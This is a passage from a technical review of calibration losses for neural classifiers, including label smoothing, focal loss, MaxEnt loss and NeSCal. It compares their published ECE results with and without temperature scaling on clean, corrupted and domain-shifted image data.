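| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% → 3.11% (4.18) | 5.85% → 5.22% (1.06) | 13.31% → 2.71% (1.48) | 3.82% → 3.77% (0.89) |

Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy has the highest ECE on all four datasets. After scaling, it has the lowest on three. Two of those three wins are effectively ties, because the leads over the runner-up (0.08 points on SVHN and 0.02 on CIFAR-100) are smaller than the 0.2 to 0.3 point variation between runs. The clear result is on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling hardly helped label smoothing.

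Wang and colleagues explain this with plots of accuracy against confidence. On CIFAR-10, the regularised networks were still overconfident on the images they were least sure of, with or without temperature scaling. Label smoothing also caps confidence on the easiest images (at about 0.955 with ε = 0.05 and ten classes), so a network that is almost always right on those images is underconfident there. A single temperature raises or lowers confidence for both groups together, and the best compromise was 0.96, close to the value of 1 that changes nothing. They conclude that these losses only align the average confidence of the whole dataset with its accuracy.

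They also tried histogram binning, a post-hoc method that sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the held-out accuracy of its bin. It corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence, and it reduced label smoothing's calibration error on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, against 0.74% for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy had the lowest average error on all four datasets, but often by very little. So a more flexible correction removed most of the error that temperature scaling left in the smoothed network.

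### The strength has to match the accuracy

Small changes in strength could raise the ECE a lot, and the best strength differed between datasets. For SVHN, the easiest dataset, the best values were ε = 0.01 for label smoothing and γ = 1 for focal loss. For CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, they were ε = 0.09 and γ = 5.

To see whether accuracy drives this, Wang and colleagues trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on more images were more accurate, and the regularisation that worked best for them was weaker. This is the expected result if the losses lower confidence uniformly, because the best reduction equals the gap between confidence and accuracy, which shrinks as accuracy rises.

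It is also a bad sign for dataset shift, because an ε or γ tuned on clean data is tuned for one level of accuracy, and shift changes that level. Wang and colleagues did not test this and left shift to future work. A fitted temperature has the same weakness, but refitting one takes much less computation than retraining. In their experiments, temperature scaling gave low calibration errors even with the smallest held-out sets they tried, 1,000 images or 200 newsgroup posts.

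### Do the losses erase information about difficulty?

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that regularisation destroys the network's information about which inputs are hard. They offer two pieces of evidence.

In one experiment, they fitted the best temperature on the test data after every epoch, which gives the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could reach. With label smoothing, this lowest ECE fell at first, then began rising at about epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and after the first learning-rate cut on the other two datasets. Stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and larger. They conjecture that networks learn easy images first, and that the regulariser lowers confidence on those images while the network is still fitting the hard ones, until the two are difficult to tell apart. With strong focal loss, the lowest ECE was high throughout and didn't rise much.

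In the other, they measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. The largest logits covered a wide range under cross-entropy but a narrow one under label smoothing and the L1 penalty, where the values for early-learned and late-learned images overlapped. Tao and colleagues, in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023), accept the argument and use the range of the largest logits to measure how much information about difficulty a network keeps. By that measure, dual focal loss falls between cross-entropy and focal loss.

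Testing whether information is lost requires a score that includes refinement, such as the Brier score or the average cross-entropy on test data. The range of the logits is a poor measure, because dividing all logits by ten makes it ten times narrower without losing any information. The overlap between easy and hard images is better evidence, but it concerns training images, nearly all of which a large network ends up classifying correctly. ECE can't show whether information is lost, because even a network that gave every image the same confidence could have an ECE close to zero.

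### Inverse focal loss

If losses that lower confidence make a network harder to correct afterwards, a loss that raises confidence might make it easier. Wang and colleagues first tried negative coefficients for label smoothing and for penalties on the logits, but accuracy collapsed or training failed even when the coefficients were tiny. For label smoothing, this is probably because a negative ε lets the loss fall without limit as the probability of any wrong class approaches zero, even if the true class stays improbable.

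They then turned focal loss round, into the inverse focal loss that AdaFocal later used:

$$L_{IFL} = -(1+p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The loss gives an image more weight as *p*, the probability of the true class, grows. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$(1+p)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p\,(1+p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

With γ = 3, this factor for inverse focal loss is 0.5 at *p* = 0.1, 1.04 at *p* = 0.5 and 5.8 at *p* = 0.9. For focal loss, it falls from 1.29 to 0.004 over the same range. So inverse focal loss puts more weight on images the network has already learned and less on those it keeps getting wrong.

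The loss isn't proper, and it favours overconfident predictions. With two classes and γ = 1, if an input belongs to its likelier class 70% of the time, the output that minimises the expected loss is about 0.82. Without correction, the loss accordingly gave higher ECE than cross-entropy or focal loss in most cases.

After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar accuracy. Cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss was better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but worse on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and showed no clear trend with γ. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best loss depends on the dataset. Their data support this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that overconfidence is harmless.

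### The disagreement with Mukhoti and colleagues

Mukhoti and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. When they applied temperature scaling to both models, focal loss with their image-dependent γ beat cross-entropy in all 11 pairings of dataset and network they tested.

Studies disagree less about the other losses. In the same results, label smoothing plus temperature scaling had a higher ECE than cross-entropy plus temperature scaling in all 11 pairings, so the two groups agree on label smoothing. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) also found that temperature scaling made cross-entropy at least as well calibrated as label smoothing on CIFAR-10. MMCE with temperature scaling beat cross-entropy with temperature scaling in five of Mukhoti and colleagues' pairings and lost in six.

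The main dispute is over focal loss. The next table compares the two studies with Komisarenko and Kull's later five-seed runs. All results use γ = 3 except those of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, which use γ = 5. Each cell gives the figure for cross-entropy, then the one for focal loss, and ECE is measured after temperature scaling.

| Study and network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
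| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 32 layers | 90.5% / 87.8% | 0.95% / 1.39% | 64.6% / 60.4% | 1.35% / 2.14% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, 50 layers | 95.1% / 94.8% | 1.35% / 1.42% | 76.7% / 77.3% | 3.42% / 1.97% |
| Komisarenko and Kull, 50 layers | 95.0% / 94.3% | 1.03% / 1.48% | 77.6% / 77.3% | 3.01% / 1.28% |

The three studies largely agree on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy does as well as focal loss or slightly better in all of them, and focal loss lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, focal loss does better than cross-entropy in the two studies with 50-layer networks and worse in the one with a 32-layer network.

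Several differences in the set-up could explain that.

The 32-layer network was far less accurate than the larger networks, and its cross-entropy version was unusually easy to correct, with an ECE after temperature scaling of 1.35% against their 3% or more. Focal loss may add a benefit only when a network has memorised its training set and a single temperature can't correct the resulting miscalibration. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their image experiments on the two CIFAR sets with a 110-layer network.

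Wang and colleagues found that focal loss lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 on 20 Newsgroups. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments with a fixed γ = 3, the largest drop was 2.6 points, also on 20 Newsgroups, and accuracy rose on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks. A network that has lost 13.7 points of accuracy differs so much from the original that comparing their calibration is weak evidence about the loss itself.

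I think the strength of the regularisation matters most for interpreting the 2021 study. Wang and colleagues chose each coefficient by its ECE on the test data before temperature scaling, then reused it after scaling. This favours the regularised losses before scaling and disadvantages them after it, because the strength that best offsets overconfidence is too high for a network that temperature scaling will correct anyway. On 20 Newsgroups they selected γ = 5, though in their own later experiment γ = 1 gave the lowest ECE after scaling of all the losses they tried there. Mukhoti and colleagues chose γ = 3 from 1, 2 and 3 on held-out data and used it on every dataset.

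Mukhoti and colleagues fitted temperatures by ECE rather than cross-entropy because this gave stronger baselines. Komisarenko and Kull found that this choice improved ECE by about 20% on average. On CIFAR-10, where ECE after temperature scaling is near 1%, that is 0.2 points, about the size of the differences under dispute. A 20% improvement is too small to explain the CIFAR-100 results.

### A fairer test after scaling

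Komisarenko and Kull also report the average cross-entropy on test data after temperature scaling, where lower is better. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so it measures refinement as well as calibration.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 1 | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, γ = 7 | FLSD-53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
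| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.21 | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 |

On CIFAR-100, focal loss with γ = 3 was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy, but its probabilities were better by 0.07, several times the spread between runs. Lowering confidence everywhere can't explain this gain, because the cross-entropy network was already using its best temperature. On Tiny-ImageNet, part of focal loss's gain comes from higher accuracy (51.6% against 49.9% for cross-entropy). On CIFAR-10, focal loss was worse than cross-entropy at every γ.

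The CIFAR-10 results also show that ECE can mislead. The network trained with focal loss at γ = 7 had a scaled ECE of 0.66%, compared with 1.03% for the one trained with cross-entropy, but it was the least accurate network in the comparison and had the worst average cross-entropy.

The image-dependent schedule FLSD-53 is almost the same loss as a constant γ = 3, yet in these runs it did no better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, and the fitted temperatures were 1.20 and 0.87. Either the small difference in the gradient on hard images matters a great deal, or something else varied between the runs. Until this is explained, the CIFAR-100 gain is decent but not conclusive evidence for focal loss.

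It is also unclear what these losses might do besides lower confidence. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) attributes part of focal loss's gain to its effect on entropy and suggests that weighting images by difficulty likely contributes too. Of the two, only the weighting treats images differently.

### Lowering confidence on chosen images

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, also criticise existing losses for regularising easy and hard images alike. Their method, DREG, ranks the images in each training batch by loss. It trains the model only towards equal probabilities for all classes on the hardest share, and uses plain cross-entropy on the rest.

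They built a dataset with known hard images by keeping eight classes of CIFAR-10 and giving every image from the other two a random label from the eight. About 20% of the images then have no right answer, so a calibrated network should have a confidence of about 1/8 on them. They did the same with CIFAR-100, keeping 80 classes. The table gives the ECE on the randomly labelled test images alone.

| Loss | 8 classes | 80 classes |
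| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| Label smoothing | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Focal loss | 67.1% | 53.2% |
| Inverse focal loss | 14.0% | 46.3% |
| DREG | 10.2% | 15.4% |

Focal loss still left the network more than 50 points overconfident on images nobody could classify. This is plausible because focal loss puts relatively more weight on images where the true class gets a low probability, and many of those here have random labels that the network can only memorise. Inverse focal loss has the opposite weighting and did better in both cases. Cross-entropy's results with eight classes varied by 23 points between runs, so its apparent lead over focal loss there isn't meaningful.

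Han and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the proportion of hard images, which DREG needs as a setting. They also compared the losses without temperature scaling, so part of label smoothing's gain may again come from lowering confidence on every image. On Food101, a set of food photographs without such relabelling, focal loss had an ECE of 1.3%, compared with 3.7% for DREG and 4.8% for cross-entropy. A network learns to be less confident only on the kinds of hard images in its training set, which may not resemble the hard images it is given after a shift.

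### Training the correction along with the network

Wang and colleagues proposed treating training and post-hoc calibration as one problem. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found that weight decay, which penalises large weights, also makes networks harder to calibrate after training. So this difficulty isn't limited to losses that act on confidence.

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the network and its correction together, on the same training images and with the same cross-entropy loss. The only change is that the correction learns more slowly than the rest. The correction can be a temperature, but they found that the network's own last layer works as well. Using that layer adds no parameters, and the only new setting is its learning rate. For 101-layer networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training generally matched or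 beat the corresponding post-hoc method in accuracy, Brier score and average cross-entropy, though most differences were within the variation between runs.

It is unclear why this should calibrate a network on new data, since the correction uses only the images the network is being trained to fit, which is also why calibration penalties fade. Slowing the last layer's learning may just keep its weights from growing as large, and Mukhoti and colleagues traced overconfidence to growing weights. In that case the method would be another way to hold confidence down, using a learning rate instead of ε or γ.

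## Do the losses keep calibration on corrupted images?

Overconfidence grows on corrupted images, so a loss that mainly lowers confidence on every input should give a lower ECE there, even if the network has learned nothing about which images are corrupted. The published results mostly fit this prediction, but they don't show that any of these losses beats cross-entropy with temperature scaling on corrupted images.

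### The corrupted test sets

CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C apply the recipe of ImageNet-C to smaller images. The 15 standard corruptions are:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each CIFAR set contains the 10,000 test images at severities 1 to 5 for every corruption, for a total of 750,000 images.

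*MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) uses 19 corruption types, including four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) uses the 15 standard types, or 14 on Tiny-ImageNet-C, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

An average over severities also can't show whether a loss has produced a network that is calibrated on clean data or one that has low confidence. Images at severity 1 are close to clean, so they favour a network that is calibrated on clean data. Accuracy is much lower at severity 5, which favours a network with low confidence.

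### How MaxEnt loss works

Neo and colleagues designed MaxEnt loss for shifted data. They based it on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts. The shift is not known in advance, but the class frequencies in the training data are. Neo and colleagues argue that predictions should stay close to those frequencies, especially as the images become less like the training data.

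To turn the frequencies into constraints, they number the classes and use the mean and variance of the class numbers. Ten equally common classes numbered 0 to 9 have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25. The mean version adds two terms to focal loss:

$$L = L_{FL} + \lambda\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_k k\,p_k - \mu_G\Bigr) + \Bigl(\sum_k k\,p_k - \mu_L\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here μ_G is the mean class number over the whole training set (the global constraint), μ_L is the image's own class number (the local constraint), and λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the strength of both constraints. A second version constrains the squares of the class numbers, and a third combines the mean with the variance.

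A root-finder computes the multipliers once before training, so they need no tuning. In the textbook calculation, the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean assigns class k a probability proportional to e^(−λk), with λ set to produce that mean. The Newton–Raphson method finds λ by starting from a guess and repeatedly taking a step equal to the remaining error divided by the slope. For a target mean of 4.0, it goes from λ = 0 to 0.0606 and then to 0.0610, which gives class 0 a probability of 0.130 and class 9 a probability of 0.075.

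For equally common classes, however, the same calculation gives λ = 0, because the uniform distribution already has a mean of 4.5. The classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are equally common, so the global constraint alone should leave focal loss unchanged. In one experiment that fits this, Neo and colleagues removed the local constraints. The three versions then had about the same calibration at every severity and were underconfident on mildly corrupted images, as expected if all three were focal loss.

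Any benefit must then come from the local constraints, and it is hard to see how. In the mean version, μ_G and μ_L are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. The remaining gradient applies the same pull towards one end of the list of classes, whatever the true class, and the order of that list is arbitrary. The code may do something that the formula leaves out, such as taking the absolute value of each gap. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that sharing one multiplier between the global and local constraints may not be ideal.

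### MaxEnt loss on corrupted images

They trained an 18-layer network on each CIFAR set and a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, with three random seeds each. The table gives ECE on the corrupted sets, with accuracy in brackets. They report one figure for each set and do not state the corruption severity.

| Loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 14.5% (77.9%) | 10.2% (52.5%) | 15.7% (25.2%) |
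| Focal loss | 9.3% (77.8%) | 8.8% (52.8%) | 13.9% (24.4%) |
| Inverse focal loss | 16.4% (77.9%) | 13.1% (52.8%) | 16.3% (26.4%) |
| AvUC | 17.8% (77.8%) | 25.4% (51.2%) | 11.3% (25.9%) |
| Soft AvUC | 10.7% (72.3%) | 11.7% (47.7%) | 10.8% (21.8%) |
| MaxEnt, mean | 8.7% (77.1%) | 6.3% (52.7%) | 10.2% (22.0%) |
| MaxEnt, variance | 8.9% (76.8%) | 8.6% (51.7%) | 9.4% (21.2%) |
| MaxEnt, both | 11.5% (76.6%) | 7.3% (52.2%) | 10.5% (22.6%) |

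MaxEnt loss has the lowest ECE on all three sets. On CIFAR-10-C, though, the mean version's ECE is only 0.6 points lower than focal loss's, and it is 0.7 points less accurate. The best evidence for the method comes from CIFAR-100-C, where the mean version's ECE is 2.5 points lower at nearly the same accuracy.

The average confidence of each network explains most of the ranking on CIFAR-10-C. Neo and colleagues also report a calibration error that needs no bins and falls below ECE when overconfidence at some confidence levels offsets underconfidence at others. For cross-entropy the two measures agree, so the network is overconfident at every level and its average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, or about 92%. The same sum gives about 95% for AvUC, 94% for inverse focal loss, 87% for focal loss and 86% for the mean version of MaxEnt loss. These five networks differ in accuracy by less than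 a percentage point, and ranking them by ECE or by average confidence gives the same order.

Soft AvUC is an exception to this pattern. Its average confidence was only about 82%, but its accuracy was 5.6 points lower than cross-entropy's, so its ECE was still higher than focal loss's.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, MaxEnt loss lowered accuracy as well as ECE. With the variance version, average confidence was about 10 points lower than with cross-entropy (31% against 41%), and accuracy was 4 points lower. ECE improved by 6.3 points because confidence fell more than accuracy did. The main comparison reports three calibration measures but no proper loss, such as the Brier score, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities became more useful.

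### The missing temperature-scaled baseline

The comparison doesn't include cross-entropy with temperature scaling. In the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, a temperature fitted on clean data cut the median ECE on shifted CIFAR-10 images by 61%, from 12.7% to 4.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, focal loss cut ECE by 36% and the mean version of MaxEnt loss by 40%. These reductions are only roughly comparable because the networks and the averaging differ, but they give no reason to expect MaxEnt loss to beat temperature scaling.

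The figures in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark show that temperature scaling can help on images even when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Neo and colleagues cite the same benchmark to support their claim that it helps only when the two distributions match.

Adding temperature scaling to the paper's own loss lowered the ECE of the mean version on CIFAR-10-C from 8.7% to 6.9%, but raised it on CIFAR-100-C from 6.3% to 11.1%. The candidate temperatures were 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. All of these lower the network's confidence, even if it was already well calibrated on clean data, which probably explains the result on CIFAR-100-C. Adding label smoothing with a small ε of 0.01 raised the ECE there even more, to 15.4%.

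### Accuracy versus uncertainty under corruption

AvUC had the highest ECE of the losses on both corrupted CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-100-C, the network trained with it classified 51% of the images correctly, with an average confidence of about 76%. This agrees with what Karandikar and colleagues found for ordinary networks. It is weak evidence about the networks that Krishnan and Tickoo used, which learn a distribution over their weights.

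Soft AvUC, which no longer rewards confident mistakes, did much better. Neo and colleagues report that it did not beat focal loss in Karandikar and colleagues' original experiments but did in their own, after they tuned its threshold and softness as well as they could. Their figures support that improvement over focal loss only on Tiny-ImageNet-C. On the two corrupted CIFAR sets, soft AvUC has a higher ECE than focal loss and is about 5 points less accurate.

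The comparison leaves out soft-binned ECE, MMCE, MDCA and label smoothing on its own. Horowitz and Gal tested all of these except soft-binned ECE.

### Smoothing over neighbouring images

Horowitz and Gal propose a loss called NeSCal, which trains a network to give similar probabilities to similar images. Partway through training, they find each image's ten nearest neighbours, measured by the activations of the last hidden layer. From then on, they add a penalty to cross-entropy for every pair of neighbours with different predictions. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the two predictions to their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that put no probability on the same class. If one image gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and its neighbour gets 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.09.

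They also work out when such averaging can reduce calibration error. Suppose two neighbours each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and the network assigns them confidences of 0.95 and 0.75. Averaging moves both to 0.85, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.025 to 0.005. If the network assigns both 0.95, averaging changes nothing, because it removes only the error that differs between neighbours.

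Overconfidence on a blurred test set is mostly an error that the blurred images share, so neighbour smoothing is unlikely to correct it directly.

### Losses on clean data in the 2026 comparison

Horowitz and Gal include temperature scaling for every loss they compare. The table gives the ECE of 50-layer networks on clean data before and after scaling.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
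| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46% → 0.64% | 5.90% → 1.61% | 5.75% → 1.98% |
| Label smoothing | 3.98% → 1.41% | 1.39% → 2.52% | 4.63% → 2.46% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 2.08% → 1.52% | 3.84% → 1.94% | 2.69% → 1.45% |
| Focal loss | 1.14% → 0.91% | 2.73% → 2.08% | 3.12% → 2.26% |
| MMCE | 0.83% → 0.81% | 6.02% → 1.81% | 4.56% → 1.80% |
| MDCA | 2.56% → 0.67% | 6.08% → 1.68% | 6.00% → 1.59% |
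| Soft AvUC | 2.55% → 0.66% | 5.83% → 1.88% | 6.27% → 1.39% |
| NeSCal | 2.29% → 0.60% | 3.95% → 1.63% | 2.02% → 1.74% |

Accuracy ranges from 93.2% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, 75.0% to 77.2% on CIFAR-100 and 62.4% to 65.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Before scaling, a different loss has the lowest ECE on each dataset. After scaling, most differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and cross-entropy has the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE on both CIFAR datasets. MDCA barely differs from cross-entropy before scaling, so it has little effect on confidence that could carry over to corrupted images.

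These cross-entropy networks were also far less overconfident than those of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose 50-layer network had an ECE of 17.5% on CIFAR-100. Horowitz and Gal kept the version of each network from the epoch with the lowest average cross-entropy on held-out data, probably before most of the overconfidence had developed, which leaves a calibration loss less to correct.

NeSCal was tuned more extensively than label smoothing on CIFAR-100, with 35 combinations of starting epoch and strength compared with two values of ε. Settings were chosen by average cross-entropy, whereas several of the rival methods use ECE. Cross-entropy is a sound criterion, but it may give the other losses a higher ECE than their designers would report.

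### NeSCal on corrupted images

Horowitz and Gal tested the networks on the corrupted versions of the three datasets at all five severities. Networks trained with NeSCal had lower ECE and average cross-entropy than those trained with plain cross-entropy in four of the five pairings of dataset and network, and were more accurate in all five. In the same four pairings, they were also more accurate than networks trained with any other loss tested.

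NeSCal's higher accuracy makes its lower ECE hard to interpret. If an overconfident network becomes 2 points more accurate on corrupted images at the same average confidence, its ECE falls by 2 points. NeSCal may have learned features that are more robust to corruption, which would be more valuable than lower confidence. But the result doesn't show that its confidence responds to corruption any better than that of a network trained with cross-entropy.

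It is also unclear whether temperature scaling would remove the gain, since the gain was measured against cross-entropy without scaling. On clean data, scaling removed most of the differences in ECE. NeSCal still had a lower average cross-entropy after scaling, which lower confidence alone can't explain.

### Does the clean ranking carry over?

Researchers don't agree on how the losses rank even on clean images. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) compares many of the same losses with RefCal, a newer method from Hebbalaguppe, who also led the work on MDCA. RefCal first trains a network to group images of the same class together, then fits the final classifier with a calibration loss. The comparison also uses a 50-layer network. The last column is for a version of CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class has a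 tenth as many training images as the most common. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Loss | Horowitz and Gal, CIFAR-100 | Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, uneven CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 5.90% (75.3%) | 5.95% (73.9%) | 21.70% (47.6%) |
| Cross-entropy, scaled | 1.61% (75.3%) | 8.00% (73.9%) | 28.25% (45.4%) |
| Label smoothing | 1.39% (75.2%) | 11.02% (74.7%) | 9.21% (47.8%) |
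| Margin-based smoothing | 3.84% (75.7%) | 4.80% (75.9%) | 8.36% (48.1%) |
| MMCE | 6.02% (75.0%) | 8.67% (72.7%) | 25.90% (49.1%) |

The two studies report almost the same ECE for plain cross-entropy, but label smoothing is the best calibrated loss in one and the worst in the other. In Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' results, temperature scaling also made cross-entropy's calibration worse, which is odd for a correction fitted on held-out data from the same distribution. On the uneven data, the scaled and unscaled networks differ in accuracy, which temperature scaling can't change, so the two rows must come from different networks, and the temperature scaling baseline is too weak to use.

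The last column shows how a ranking can reverse when accuracy falls. Label smoothing has almost twice the ECE of cross-entropy on the ordinary version of CIFAR-100 but less than half of it on the uneven version, where accuracy is about 27 points lower. Smoothing probably made the first network underconfident, while the same reduction in confidence suited the less accurate second one. This isn't a corruption test, because the networks trained on different data. But corruption also lowers accuracy, so a similar reversal is likely between clean images and severity 5.

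MMCE didn't benefit in this way. Its ECE was higher than cross-entropy's on both versions, which fits the earlier point that the penalty has little to reduce in large networks. When Hebbalaguppe and colleagues used MMCE as the second stage of RefCal, ECE on the uneven data fell from 25.9% to 7.9%, but accuracy also rose by almost 7 points, so part of the improvement in ECE comes from better classification.

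### Low accuracy and few seeds

Both corruption studies come from papers that propose a rival loss, and both rely on few training runs. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten-class networks had a small ECE with only about 16% accuracy, because their predictions were nearly uniform. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet-C is also low, between 21% and 26%, so a low ECE there is weak evidence of useful confidence.

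He also warns about low statistical power. A common test for paired runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a *p*-value below 0.0625 with five seeds, even if one loss does better on every seed. The minimum is 0.25 with the three seeds of Neo and colleagues and 0.125 with the four that Horowitz and Gal mostly used, so this test could not find a significant difference on any single dataset in either study. Horowitz and Gal ran it across their datasets instead, but several of their settings share data, and they call the results exploratory.

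### What ImageNet-C might show

Neither corruption study includes ImageNet-C. Focal loss would be worth testing there, because Ghosh and colleagues found that it left a 50-layer network about 17 points underconfident on clean ImageNet.

Lowering a network's confidence by 17 points brings it closer to accuracy whenever the network was more than 8.5 points overconfident. In Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, the plain network had a median ECE of 10.2% on shifted ImageNet images. If that ECE was all overconfidence, and focal loss lowered confidence by as much on corrupted images as on clean ones, focal loss would be better calibrated than unscaled cross-entropy on more than half of the corrupted versions, despite being badly miscalibrated on ordinary photographs.

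## Do the losses keep calibration on data from new domains?

Corruption benchmarks damage images from the same source as the training data, at five levels of severity. A new hospital or country can change the camera, the people and how common each class is, all at once. Researchers can't increase these shifts in graded steps, so they have to test on whatever data is available from a second source.

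A change in how common the classes are, unlike blur or noise, makes a network overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, and its probabilities there are calibrated. At another hospital 30% of patients are ill, but ill and healthy lungs look the same as at the first. X-rays that the network gives a 90% chance of being healthy are then healthy only 70% of the time, so it is overconfident when it predicts "healthy". Those it gives a 50% chance of illness show illness 79% of the time, so it is underconfident when it predicts "ill". A loss that lowers confidence on every input makes that underconfidence worse.

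### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues compared the losses on eight tasks with natural shifts.

| Task | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data | Class mix changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes | No |
| Objects and living things (Entity30) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes | No |
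| Tumour in tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with other staining | No |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One X-ray collection | Another collection | Yes |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | United States | India and France | Yes |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner | Five other scanners and a second image type | No |
| Wild animals | 182 | Some camera locations | Other locations | Yes |
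| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches | Yes |

They trained six kinds of network from scratch on every task with each of five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, the entropy penalty, label smoothing and the entropy penalty together, and focal loss. That makes 240 networks. The other 180 started from image encoders pretrained on large collections, four for each task and a fifth for the medical ones. These totals allow only one training run per combination, so the averages are over kinds of network, not random seeds. Some test sets are also small (1,700 images for living things and 498 from one mammography scanner), and binned ECE is biased upwards on sets of that size.

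Roschewitz and colleagues used the same strengths for all tasks, choosing the values that gave the best average calibration on clean data. They used clean data because someone who deploys a network can't tune it on shifted data that has not arrived yet. But the same strengths lower confidence more when there are more classes. With both penalties at these settings, an ideal network gives an unmistakable image a confidence of 0.96 with two classes, 0.92 with ten and 0.86 with 345.

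### Results without any correction

Among networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with the entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty was as consistent on its own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, was similar for all the losses, so the gain came from better probabilities rather than higher accuracy.

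Roschewitz and colleagues plot the results for focal loss but don't give the numerical values. The counts imply that focal loss had the lowest ECE on at most one task and the lowest Brier score on at most two.

Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty is essential, but their experiment can't rule out that the combination helps only because it is stronger than the label smoothing they tested alone. For ten classes, the two penalties together have almost the same ideal outputs as label smoothing alone with ε = 0.1, and they tested label smoothing alone only at ε = 0.05. A run at ε = 0.1 would have shown whether the entropy penalty adds anything.

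The better Brier scores don't show whether the combination helped the networks identify hard inputs, because lowering a heavily overconfident network's confidence on every input also improves its Brier score.

### Results after correction

Once Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy on shifted data. They ran a significance test over every pairing of loss and correction, and for nearly all the corrections they found no significant difference between the losses. Because the test compares dozens of pairings at once, it could miss small differences. Still, they advise that a calibration loss is unnecessary if one plans to correct the network afterwards. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that such losses mostly lower confidence, but Wang and colleagues also claim that the losses make later correction harder.

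The correction that worked best for single networks is temperature scaling with one change. To the held-out clean images, one adds a small number of images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones. Each texture gets the same target for every class, 1/*K*, and the temperature *T* minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} -\ln p_y(x;T)\;+\;\sum_{\text{unrelated}} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x;T)$$

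where p_k(x; T) is the probability of class *k* after dividing the logits by *T*, and *y* is the true class. The second sum is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so the textures push the temperature up.

The invented two-class network from earlier stayed 19 points overconfident on shifted images when its temperature, 1.3, was fitted on clean images alone. Adding one texture for every ten clean images raises the fitted temperature to 1.7 if the network is 98% confident on textures too. Overconfidence on shifted images then falls to 14 points, but the network becomes 4 points underconfident on clean ones. If the network is only 85% confident on textures, the temperature is 1.4 and the changes are smaller.

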